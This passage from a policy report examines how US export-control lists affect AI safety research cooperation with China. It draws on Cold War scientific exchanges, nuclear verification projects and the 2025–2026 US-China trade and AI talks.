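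The patent results apply only partly to AI safety. A chip engineer who loses an American colleague loses practical knowledge of machines and materials that no publication contains. A safety researcher in the same position can still read the colleague's papers and copy methods from them, often with the code, but she loses advice on which experiments failed and why, and early sight of results that will take months to appear. A listing should therefore mostly slow the spread of safety findings rather than stop it, except where the findings are secret.

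*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) projects that cutting the United States off from all foreign science would reduce the productivity of American innovation in AI by more than half. Listing a few laboratories is a far smaller restriction.

### When publicity leads to a listing

Listings may also make Chinese organisations publish less. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States often listed Chinese supercomputer centres and companies after they announced new machines, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers.

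The paper says only that American actions, including chip export controls as well as listings, may have encouraged this secrecy. The number of Chinese machines its researchers could find also rose again in 2024. Still, the incentive for secrecy is clear, and it is stronger for AI. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that its new model is very good at breaking into computer networks. Reporting this publicly would help other countries prepare, but American officials could cite the report as evidence of the model's military value. The laboratory would be safer publishing only the model's mathematics scores.

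### The inspection deadline

BIS checks some foreign buyers by sending officials to visit, either before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. In China the government has to arrange the visit, and for years it often failed to. When BIS cannot check a company, it puts the company on the Unverified List. Americans can still sell to a listed company, but they cannot use licence exceptions, and they need a signed statement from the buyer even for goods that require no licence.

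On 7 October 2022 BIS attached deadlines to the process, which the law firm Thompson Hine describes as two periods of 60 days:

1. BIS requests a visit. If the foreign government's inaction prevents it for 60 days, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List.
2. The company and its government get another 60 days. If the visit takes place and satisfies BIS, the company can come off the list.
3. If the government still prevents the visit, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

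For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began that day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

The policy put pressure on companies over something many of them did not control. The law firm WSGR noted that many Chinese companies had blamed their government's policies for the failed checks. In *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that a company could pose a risk through circumstances "outside of its own control" and said it could list a company because its government kept refusing to allow checks. This was unfair to a company that wanted the visit, but it gave Beijing a reason to stop refusing, because Chinese companies could now lose their American suppliers.

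Beijing began to allow the visits within weeks.

| Date | Chinese organisations removed from the Unverified List after checks | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 9 | BIS puts 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List, including YMTC and three universities |
| December 2022 | 25 | BIS moves nine Russian companies to the Entity List over blocked checks, and YMTC for other reasons |
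| August 2023 | 27 | BIS also removes six organisations in other countries |
| December 2023 | 4 | BIS puts 13 more Chinese organisations on the Unverified List |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had completed the October 2022 checks before it announced the deadlines, which leaves 56 Chinese removals in the 14 months afterwards. BIS credited the Chinese government's cooperation for the first 25. When it announced the August removals, Matthew Axelrod, the official in charge of enforcement, spoke of the "concrete benefit" of cooperating with a check, as quoted in WTTL's *BIS Clears Verification Backlog, Credits Policy Change*.

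According to LexBlog, the Russian companies were the first BIS added to the Entity List on the new ground. Russia's government had kept blocking visits, and by then Russia had little trade with the United States left to protect.

### Why the threat worked

The process for getting off the Unverified List was unusually clear. A company knew which test it had to pass and how long it had, and a single Commerce Department official could remove it. By contrast, no published test guarantees removal from the Entity List. China also gave up little by allowing the visits, because an inspector who confirms that a machine is where the buyer said it would be learns few secrets.

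The American and Chinese presidents met in Bali in November 2022, and Beijing may also have allowed the first visits partly to improve relations. The policy did not clear the list quickly or completely. Ningbo III Lasers, one of the companies removed in December 2023, had been on it for 14 months, and Albertson and colleagues counted just over a hundred Chinese companies on it at the end of 2025. Some of these may be firms that BIS could not find at their stated addresses, a problem that Chinese officials could not fix.

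The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) wrote that it moved YMTC to the Entity List that December for reasons "not related to the prevention of an end-use check". So a company on the Unverified List could not count on an inspection to keep it off the stricter list. If BIS often listed companies for other reasons soon after they had cooperated, companies would have much less reason to cooperate.

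AI officials could most easily copy this policy's clear way to get off the list. The Commerce Department has not told Zhipu or the Beijing academy which action, if any, would get it removed, so neither has much to gain by opening its records to American officials.

Inspection visits would be much harder to use for AI safety cooperation. An inspector can read the serial number on a chip-making machine and see whether it has moved. But if an American laboratory sends secret test software to Beijing, the recipient can duplicate it in seconds, and an inspector can't confirm that every copy has been deleted. Research findings are even harder to control, because scientists retain what they have learned.

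Even for hardware, a visit is weaker evidence in AI than in most industries. Officials can count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can train a medical model one week and a military one the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American chip controls rely on someone being able to verify how a buyer uses the chips and detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide a way to do either. Inspectors would need monitoring built into the chips or access to a laboratory's training records, and China would give up far more by allowing either than it did by allowing a factory visit.

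### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

The RISC-V Foundation avoided the risk of American restrictions by leaving the United States. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions a processor understands, and anyone may design chips with it without paying a royalty. The foundation that maintained it was set up in Delaware in 2015 as a non-profit, with members around the world.

No American restriction had affected the RISC-V Foundation when it decided to leave the United States. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members were "concerned about possible geopolitical disruption", as reported in the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. Members had said they would be much more comfortable if the organisation were incorporated elsewhere. The board approved the move unanimously, according to Fierce Sensors' *RISC-V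 moves to neutral Switzerland over trade disruption*, and the Swiss association was formed in March 2020. Now called RISC-V International, it says it takes no political position on behalf of any region.

The RISC-V foundation's move from Delaware to Zurich affected its members' confidence more than its legal position. American export rules apply to American technology in both places, and RISC-V's main protection is that its specifications are public. The move did remove the risk that the US government would order an American foundation to exclude its Chinese members.

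In 2023 members of Congress from both parties still urged the government to limit American work on RISC-V with Chinese organisations, because they feared that China would use the standard to escape its dependence on Western chip designs. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks. A licence requirement could bind American engineers wherever the association was based. But the standard was already published, so Chinese companies would keep using and extending it while Americans lost influence over it, much as BIS feared would happen with 5G.

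AI safety organisations could follow RISC-V's example and base their open work outside the United States. A conference or standards group based in Switzerland or Singapore would be less exposed to a sudden American order, and Chinese members might trust it more. NeurIPS, for instance, drafted its rule on sanctioned institutions because it belongs to an American foundation. Moving would do little for secret tests, because sending an unpublished American test to a listed laboratory would still require a licence, even if it went through an office in Geneva.

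## Scientific exchange between rival states since 1958

American and Soviet scientists began visiting one another's laboratories under a formal programme in 1959, while Washington restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union. American officials mostly judged each visitor and topic separately. When officials designate an organisation as military-linked, they make a single judgement about the whole organisation.

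### Matching visits month for month

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a general exchange agreement in January 1958. It covered culture, education and technology, and the Soviet side asked for a clause that let the two national academies arrange their own programme, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). Moscow's priority was technology, and Washington often withheld approval for technical visits until the Soviets accepted more cultural ones.

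The American and Soviet academies of sciences signed their agreement in July 1959. Each would send about 20 prominent scientists over two years, at least half of them its own members, to lecture and see research in progress. An appendix, which the National Research Council reprints, lists further visits by field, number of people and length. The Soviets wanted to send 18 people on one-month visits, and the Americans 17. Each side also wanted to send six people on longer research stays totaling 32 months.

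Both lists included cancer, organ transplants, influenza and radio astronomy, but the Soviets also asked to study automatic control and gas dynamics, which matter for missiles and aircraft. The sending academy paid salaries and international fares, and the host paid for lodging, medical care and research materials.

Even with equal numbers on each side, the two countries disagreed about which subjects were acceptable. In 1959 the Americans proposed research on cold climates, which would have taken their scientists close to Soviet missile sites and radar stations in the far north. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel, 2025) quotes an American geologist who wrote that the Soviets "froze up like permafrost". The US government also used visas to keep Soviet visitors out of particular laboratories and off particular topics. It sometimes refused a visa even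 when the American host argued that his own work was already in print and the Soviet work was unknown, so the United States could only gain.

The academies' programme peaked at 167 person-months in each direction in the mid-1970s. By then the governments had added 11 scientific agreements of their own. A review for the American academy in 1977 concluded that the Americans had probably taught more than they had learned, but that the programme was still worthwhile.

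Scientific exchange with the Soviet Union brought the United States some concrete gains. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, told Congress in January 1980 that Soviet wastewater treatment methods would have cost $55 million to develop at home, and that Soviet fusion results had saved about $10 million and up to two years of experiments (U.S. Congress, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange*, 1980). Press was defending the exchange programme, so these are probably its best examples.

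The exchanges did little to improve relations between the governments. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* found that the number of people exchanged rose and fell about two years after political relations improved and worsened. This is a reason to doubt that AI safety dialogues will by themselves improve relations between the United States and China, although they may be useful for other reasons.

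### What the Americans cut in 1980

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The next month the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and the country's best-known dissident, to the closed city of Gorky.

The Carter administration cut meetings but kept the 11 agreements in force. It postponed three high-level meetings, on health, housing and agriculture, and held back a piece of American equipment for a joint project on generating electricity from hot gas. Lower-level exchanges could go ahead if they were of specific scientific interest to the United States or served a humanitarian purpose such as health. Press told Congress that the administration had deliberately kept the agreements so that officials could resume work without renegotiating them.

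The American academy made a similar distinction between joint activities and individual visits. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reports that in February 1980 the academy's council voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months. The first event affected was a conference on lasers in Arizona, to which 20 Americans and 15 Soviets had been invited. The council left individual visits to each scientist's conscience. That year, a group of climate researchers had to decide whether to attend a symposium in Siberia. Their leader polled them, the State Department quietly offered them a way to withdraw, and four of them went.

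The academy extended its six-month suspension until 1985. The National Research Council writes that individual exchanges meanwhile "continued unabated", but its own figures show that they fell to 50 person-months each way in the early 1980s, 70% below the peak. The Council attributes the drop to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the visits, so the drop was not simply a sanction.

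The US government became stricter about exchanges under President Reagan. It let the agreements on space, energy and general science lapse in 1982 but later renewed those on atomic energy and housing, according to a White House paper in the Reagan Library's *U.S.-Soviet Relations*. The broad exchange agreement had also expired after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev revived it at their Geneva summit in November 1985, according to *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), which criticized the move.

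The academy exempted a new series of arms control talks from its suspension, an exception that matters for AI. A Soviet party file in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) shows that the Americans proposed these talks in June and August 1980, during their own boycott. The Central Committee's secretaries voted on 16 December to receive an American delegation in Moscow. The two sides held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and had met 30 more times by 2004. Both academies treated the danger of nuclear war as a reason to talk while relations were bad.

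By 1985 the academy's council had concluded that the suspension had also, unintentionally, weakened its contacts in Moscow so much that they could not help the imprisoned scientists it was protesting for. It restored the full programme that year, before Sakharov was freed.

### The Corson report

Some Pentagon officials wanted to isolate Soviet science. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to find out how much military technology leaked to adversaries through open science. The Pentagon co-sponsored the study.

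Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) reported in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* that Soviet and East European intelligence services had played a part in about 70% of acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology. They attributed most of the rest to legal purchases and publications, and a very small share to scientists and students on exchanges. The memorandum followed two meetings between intelligence officials and six panel members with the highest security clearance.

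A government committee screened proposed exchange visits in advance. It formally reviewed about 7% of them and found serious technology risks in about a third of those:

7% × 1/3 ≈ 2.3%

Even then, officials usually changed the visitor's programme and let the visit proceed.

Some visitors did stray from their agreed field or evade travel limits, and a few engaged in espionage. But Deutch and colleagues also found that some intelligence officers regarded long hours in the library as suspicious, even though most American researchers keep similar hours on their own campuses.

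The panel acknowledged that the intelligence agencies had concentrated on bigger leaks and might have missed losses from open science, which they had not examined closely. It also warned that universities could become a better target as their research moved closer to manufacturing. It was particularly worried about know-how, the practical skill that a visitor picks up over months of working in a laboratory and could not get from a paper.

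The panel's main advice was to control a few narrow areas strictly and leave everything else alone. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the government should restrict university research only if the technology meets all four of these tests:

1. It is developing quickly, and the step from basic science to application is short.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
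3. Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Aerodynamic design failed the tests because the field moved too slowly to give the Soviets a quick advantage. Research on monoclonal antibodies moved fast, but the panel saw no military use for it. Parts of microelectronics fell into a "gray area". There, the panel would have let the government keep certain foreign nationals off a project and given it 60 days to comment on manuscripts, but no power to veto them.

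The panel also wanted to shorten the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies, which ran to about 700 pages. *Improving the Current System*, a chapter of the National Academies' report, proposed that in the academies' exchanges the host should choose at least half of the visitors, and either side should be able to cancel if the other used the programme for spying.

The panel based this advice on a bet it called "security by accomplishment". Although some knowledge would leak, American industry would stay ahead by turning new science into products faster than the Soviet Union could. The bet was a good one against the Soviet economy but is less safe against China, whose AI companies trail the American leaders by months and put new methods into products quickly.

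### NSDD-189

Reagan adopted much of this thinking in National Security Decision Directive 189 of September 1985. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, keeps the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work, ideally before it awards the grant. An agency therefore cannot forbid a professor to discuss unclassified research with foreigners.

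The definition of fundamental research in today's export rules comes almost unchanged from the directive and does not depend on who the foreign colleague is. This is largely why an American professor can still write a paper with a laboratory on the Entity List.

The directive has two limits. It allows other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, written soon after the directive, pointed out a loophole in it. The directive also leaves out proprietary research, which did not matter much for a physics department in 1985 but matters a great deal for AI companies.

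### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

For decades, the Soviet and American governments disagreed about whether instruments could reliably detect a secret underground nuclear test. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes this doubt as a cause of distrust and a pretext for delaying talks on a test ban.

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to conduct an experiment in verifying a nuclear test ban. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes a plan for three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The Americans could place their stations within 125 miles of the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Soviet scientists would work at a similar distance from the Nevada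 site, on land the US government did not own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*.

The partners shared the instruments' readings and ran the stations together. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987) adds that the equipment met the specifications of a planned worldwide network, so other seismologists could compare the results with their own. Neither side gave the other access to its weapons. Seismometers are unusually well suited to cooperation between rivals because they measure the size of an explosion but reveal almost nothing about how to build the bomb.

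The Soviet Union was observing a moratorium on testing when the first instruments started recording, so there was no nuclear explosion to measure. It resumed testing in February 1987 and had the Americans switch off their equipment during its tests. That September, 14 American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to find out how sensitive the stations were.

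Each side had its own reasons to take part. Gorbachev wanted the United States to join his moratorium, and Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet academy, said the project would show that a test ban could be verified (NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*). The Soviet leadership formally backed the agreement on 9 July 1986 and told the foreign ministry to inform the Americans that the government would help carry it out (*On building seismic stations*, 1986). NRDC also wanted a test ban, and the seismologists wanted data from a region that had been closed to them. One of them told the Los Angeles Times that he had "a strong suspicion" that Soviet motives were not just scientific, but that he could still do valuable experiments.

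The Reagan administration, which wanted to continue testing, was not a party to the agreement. But in 1988 the two governments ran a similar project officially, in which each measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The private project had shown that foreign scientists could work near Semipalatinsk without exposing Soviet secrets, though it is hard to know whether the governments would have agreed to these measurements without it.

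AI testers have few tools like the seismometer, which can detect a nuclear test without revealing how to build the weapon. The closest equivalent is exchanging scores on secret tests, since a score measures a dangerous ability without showing the other side how to produce it.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

Sharing safety technology was harder when the safety device was part of the weapon. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision in June 1962 to buy these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or a deranged soldier firing one.

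In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, told a public conference in Michigan what the locks on American nuclear weapons did and why the United States wanted them. He did so partly so that Moscow would hear about them. Locks on Soviet weapons would protect Americans too, because a rogue Soviet officer could also start a nuclear war. The designs and codes of the American locks remained secret.

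That may have been enough, because the early locks were fairly simple and a country that could build a hydrogen bomb could build a combination lock once it saw the point of having one. The Corson panel later said the same of technology in general, writing that the most important fact about it "is probably its very existence", as the National Academy of Sciences records. The Soviet Union eventually had comparable controls, but it is unclear whether McNaughton's speech contributed.

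Engineers built later, more sophisticated locks deep into the warhead, so explaining a lock meant explaining part of the bomb. Press reports in 2007 said that the Clinton administration had declined to share the technology with China for this reason. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered offering locks to Pakistan but decided against it, partly because of legal restrictions. Pakistani officials were also wary because they suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States instead helped pay for training and for equipment to guard Pakistan's nuclear sites.

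AI safeguards likewise vary in how risky they are to share. A laboratory can describe the idea of a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons at little risk, but handing over the working filter may reveal which questions the laboratory considers most dangerous. The Pakistani suspicion would probably recur too, since a Chinese company would have good reason to inspect any safety software from an American rival before running it.

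### The nuclear laboratories and the Cox report

In the mid-1990s the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began exchanges with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The two sides worked on ways to guard and account for nuclear material and to verify arms control agreements.

The Commerce Department put the Chinese academy, which designs warheads, on the Entity List in June 1997. The exchanges continued, and in July 1998 the programme held a joint demonstration in Beijing of equipment for protecting nuclear material. The academy's military ties are stronger than those of any Chinese AI laboratory, yet for a time the United States cooperated with it on safety while it was listed. This was possible because both governments supported the work and the American laboratories belonged to the US government.

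A spying scandal ended the programme of exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. In May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads, and that scientific exchanges were one of the ways it collected information.

American intelligence agencies had concluded a month earlier that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, so the central allegation had some support. But that December, researchers at Stanford published a rebuttal accusing the Cox committee of factual errors and unsupported conclusions. Most of the criminal case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, also collapsed. He pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologised for his treatment in jail. Nobody showed that China had stolen information through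 the joint work on protecting nuclear material.

The two countries resumed cooperation on nuclear security some years after the scandal, mainly through China's civilian atomic authority. They held another demonstration in 2005 and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016. Americans still lost years of contact with the Chinese scientists who knew most about warheads.

### The Wolf Amendment and the Kepler conference

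In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or with Chinese-owned companies, and from hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites. Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the subcommittee that set NASA's budget, wrote the rule because he was concerned about espionage and human rights. Congress has renewed it every year since.

Two years later NASA applied the rule far too widely. Its Ames Research Center in California was due to host a conference in November 2013 on planets discovered by the Kepler space telescope. The organisers turned away Chinese nationals, including some who worked at American universities, and several prominent American astronomers announced a boycott.

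Wolf wrote to NASA in October that it had misread his law. He said the restriction covered bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, not individuals at a conference open to many countries. NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, blamed managers at Ames and let the Chinese scientists apply again. The mistake stemmed partly from NASA's decision earlier that year to suspend visits by citizens of China and several other countries after a separate security scare.

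NASA reversed its ban for much the same reason as IEEE in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2026: the law had never required it. All three bans were public, and the people they excluded were well connected. If a university quietly declines to invite a Chinese speaker, the congressman who wrote the law will not send a letter correcting it, as happened with NASA.

Reversing the conference ban did not restore bilateral work. Congress has since let NASA proceed with an activity if NASA certifies in advance that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology and will not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. NASA used this route in 2023 so that researchers it funds could apply for rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back from the Moon. This came 12 years after the original ban, even though the rocks have no plausible military use.

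### State laboratories then, companies now

Cold War governments could largely commit their own scientists to exchanges. The Soviet academy's institutes belonged to the state, and a few men in Moscow could approve a seismic station or a delegation in a single vote. Much of the American side depended on federal money. Today the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu, and their knowledge is very valuable to competitors.

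The older protections for open science, including NSDD-189, fit AI badly. As early as 1982, the National Academies noted that companies were funding more and more research with both civilian and military uses, and that the government had lost its monopoly on new knowledge in some of these areas.

The seismic project is a partial exception because NRDC was a private group. But the group had no product to protect and no competitor in Moscow. A non-profit testing organisation could play a similar role in AI more easily than an AI company.

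Chinese AI is also much closer to the American level than Soviet computing was. The National Research Council reports that American reviewers found the best exchanges in fields where the two countries were roughly equal, and it reprints a 1985 comparison that rated Soviet computer science weaker than American. American safety researchers therefore have more to learn from Chinese colleagues than they would have had from Soviet ones, but China could also use leaked information faster than the Soviet Union could have.

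Corson's four criteria apply to a technology, while the Entity List applies to an organisation. A secret test of whether a model lies to its users would probably fail the third criterion, because the Chinese army would gain little from it soon. It would also fail the fourth if Chinese researchers could write an equally good test. Yet an American needs a licence to send it to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The weights of the strongest American models might well meet all four criteria, in which case the panel's approach and the list would lead to the same result.

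Doel attributes the success of US–Soviet work in the 1980s partly to the two decades scientists had already spent building trust and learning to work around official obstacles. That trust and experience helped the exchanges survive the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but did not preserve American cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the scientists who wanted to cut ties won the argument. American and Chinese AI safety researchers began their formal dialogues only in the past few years, so they have far less trust and experience to rely on in a crisis.

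## Lists as bargaining chips in the US–China talks on AI

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed it a few days earlier, after talks with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng that also covered tariffs. By then the two governments had been bargaining over their lists of each other's companies for almost a year as part of their trade negotiations.

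### How the Affiliates Rule entered a trade deal

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones (DLA Piper, 2025). It also covered companies whose owners were on the military end-user list, and some whose owners had assets frozen by the Treasury. Under the rule, a Chinese AI company could face export restrictions because of who owned it, even if no American agency had examined it.

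Ten days later China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which makers of chips, cars and weapons need. Trump and Xi settled both matters in one deal in South Korea. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the suspension of the rare-earth controls under "Chinese actions" and a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which had been in force for six weeks, under "American actions".

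| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule takes effect | – |
| 9 October 2025 | – | Announces new controls on rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Agrees to suspend the rare-earth controls, and to suspend or remove its listings of certain American companies |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends its suspensions for American organisations on two lists by two months |

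The American extension looks like a trade decision. In its notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites its legal authority and estimates the paperwork, but does not mention China or give a security reason for choosing 10 January. The trade truce runs out on the same date, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China's commerce ministry was more open about its motive. Its spokesperson said the matching extension was part of carrying out what the two sides had agreed in trade consultations, according to *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (Xinhua, 2026).

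China suspended measures against companies it had listed, while the United States suspended a rule that widened the reach of its lists, but kept the lists themselves in place. The American side of the deal included no removals from the Entity List, although the Commerce Department removed one Chinese company from it on the day the suspension began. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence stayed on the list. At most, it gained the assurance that any unlisted companies it owns could keep buying American technology.

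### The listings that Commerce did not publish

The Commerce Department has also held back new entries. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (16 June 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said the interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but that Commerce had never published the entries. An approved listing imposes no licence requirement until Commerce publishes it.

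One of the sources counted at least 75 Chinese organisations in advanced chips, chip-making equipment and AI modelling among those waiting to be listed. Others waiting had allegedly supplied Russian drones that turned up in Poland. A third source said officials had also identified, but not listed, dozens of companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

The sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the delay. The claim about Kessler's motive rests on anonymous accounts, but it is public record that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said this was the longest such gap in more than a decade.

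The Pentagon, by contrast, added Alibaba and Baidu to its own list eight days before the Reuters report. But its yearly deadline left it less free to wait, and its additions disrupted less trade because they did not ban exports.

Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical security tool. In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), Chinese academic Hu Qimu welcomed the reported delay in blacklisting the company for much the same reason, calling it "a positive signal" for US–China relations.

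The delay is hard to defend given the lists' purpose. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and tried to use shell companies to get advanced American chips. Either that is true and Commerce has been letting DeepSeek buy American technology for the sake of a tariff truce, or it is false and the committee should not have approved the listing. In both cases, companies that want to stay off the list learn that their own conduct may matter less than the state of the trade talks. The 2022 inspection policy worked partly because companies learned from it that their conduct mattered more.

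An American safety researcher may generally send DeepSeek ordinary unpublished test code without a licence, because the company is not on the Entity List. But a university lawyer who has read the Reuters report knows that Commerce could publish DeepSeek's listing at any time, most likely when relations get worse. The withheld listing could therefore deter a joint project almost as much as a published one.

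### China's lists

China's commerce ministry has two lists that work somewhat like the American ones. Companies on its unreliable entity list may not trade with China or make new investments there. The ministry added 11 American organisations to this list on 4 April 2025. Chinese companies may not send dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to organisations on the ministry's export control list. The ministry added 16 American organisations to that list the same month, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

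The ministry's announcements in November 2026 gave neither the organisations' names nor the reasons for listing them. The White House had described China's listings as retaliation in its account of the 2025 deal. Even while the listings are suspended, Chinese companies that want to deal with the organisations must apply to the authorities, who approve the applications they consider eligible. By contrast, the Affiliates Rule requires nothing of American exporters while it is suspended.

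Beijing could easily justify targeting American AI developers if it copied Washington's reasoning. Several of them sell to the Pentagon, and a signed defence contract is a more direct military tie than the ministry affiliation that the Pentagon cites against Alibaba. But China's record so far suggests that an American company's risk of being targeted depends at least as much on Washington's latest actions against Chinese companies as on the company's own contracts.

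A Chinese listing would cost some AI companies very little. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a ban on trading there would hardly reduce their sales. China's export control list could hurt them indirectly, through suppliers that need Chinese materials for servers and chips. A chip maker or phone company with Chinese factories and customers could lose much more.

Beijing can also retaliate by forbidding companies to comply with a US listing. When the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to obey the sanctions, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If it issued a similar order about an AI listing, a company doing business in both countries might have to break one country's law to follow the other's.

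A Chinese listing could matter more for research than for sales. If the ministry listed an American AI developer, a Chinese laboratory that wanted to exchange tests with it would have to determine whether the exchange counted as trade or as the export of a dual-use item. Chinese researchers would face legal doubt similar to what American researchers face with Zhipu.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments described each meeting differently.

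| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the White House fact sheet; Bessent spoke of keeping AI models from non-state actors | The leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange "by" November, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in" November, and a channel for incidents |
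| Shenzhen, November | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for human control; no mention of a military agreement |

**Beijing.** The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, soybeans, beef, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. A few days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had described a narrower aim, saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors, the Council on Foreign Relations reports.

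The White House announced a Board of Trade, through which the US and Chinese governments would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". That wording seems to exclude most of the technology that the Entity List is meant to restrict, so the board is an unlikely place to discuss listings.

On 20 September, just after meeting He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke alongside the US trade representative, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua reported only that Bessent and He Lifeng had discussed issues "relating to AI".

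Xi's state visit then produced the only text on the AI talks that both governments published in nearly matching form. The two versions, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), each set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The US and Chinese accounts differ most clearly in what they call the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, published the next day, uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter if somebody later argues that an incident with an ordinary model falls outside a channel for super intelligence, though the White House appears to use the two terms for the same thing.

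**Shenzhen.** Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the first official exchange on testing to come out of the talks, and it overlaps with the work that listings obstruct. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not include these subjects.

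The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

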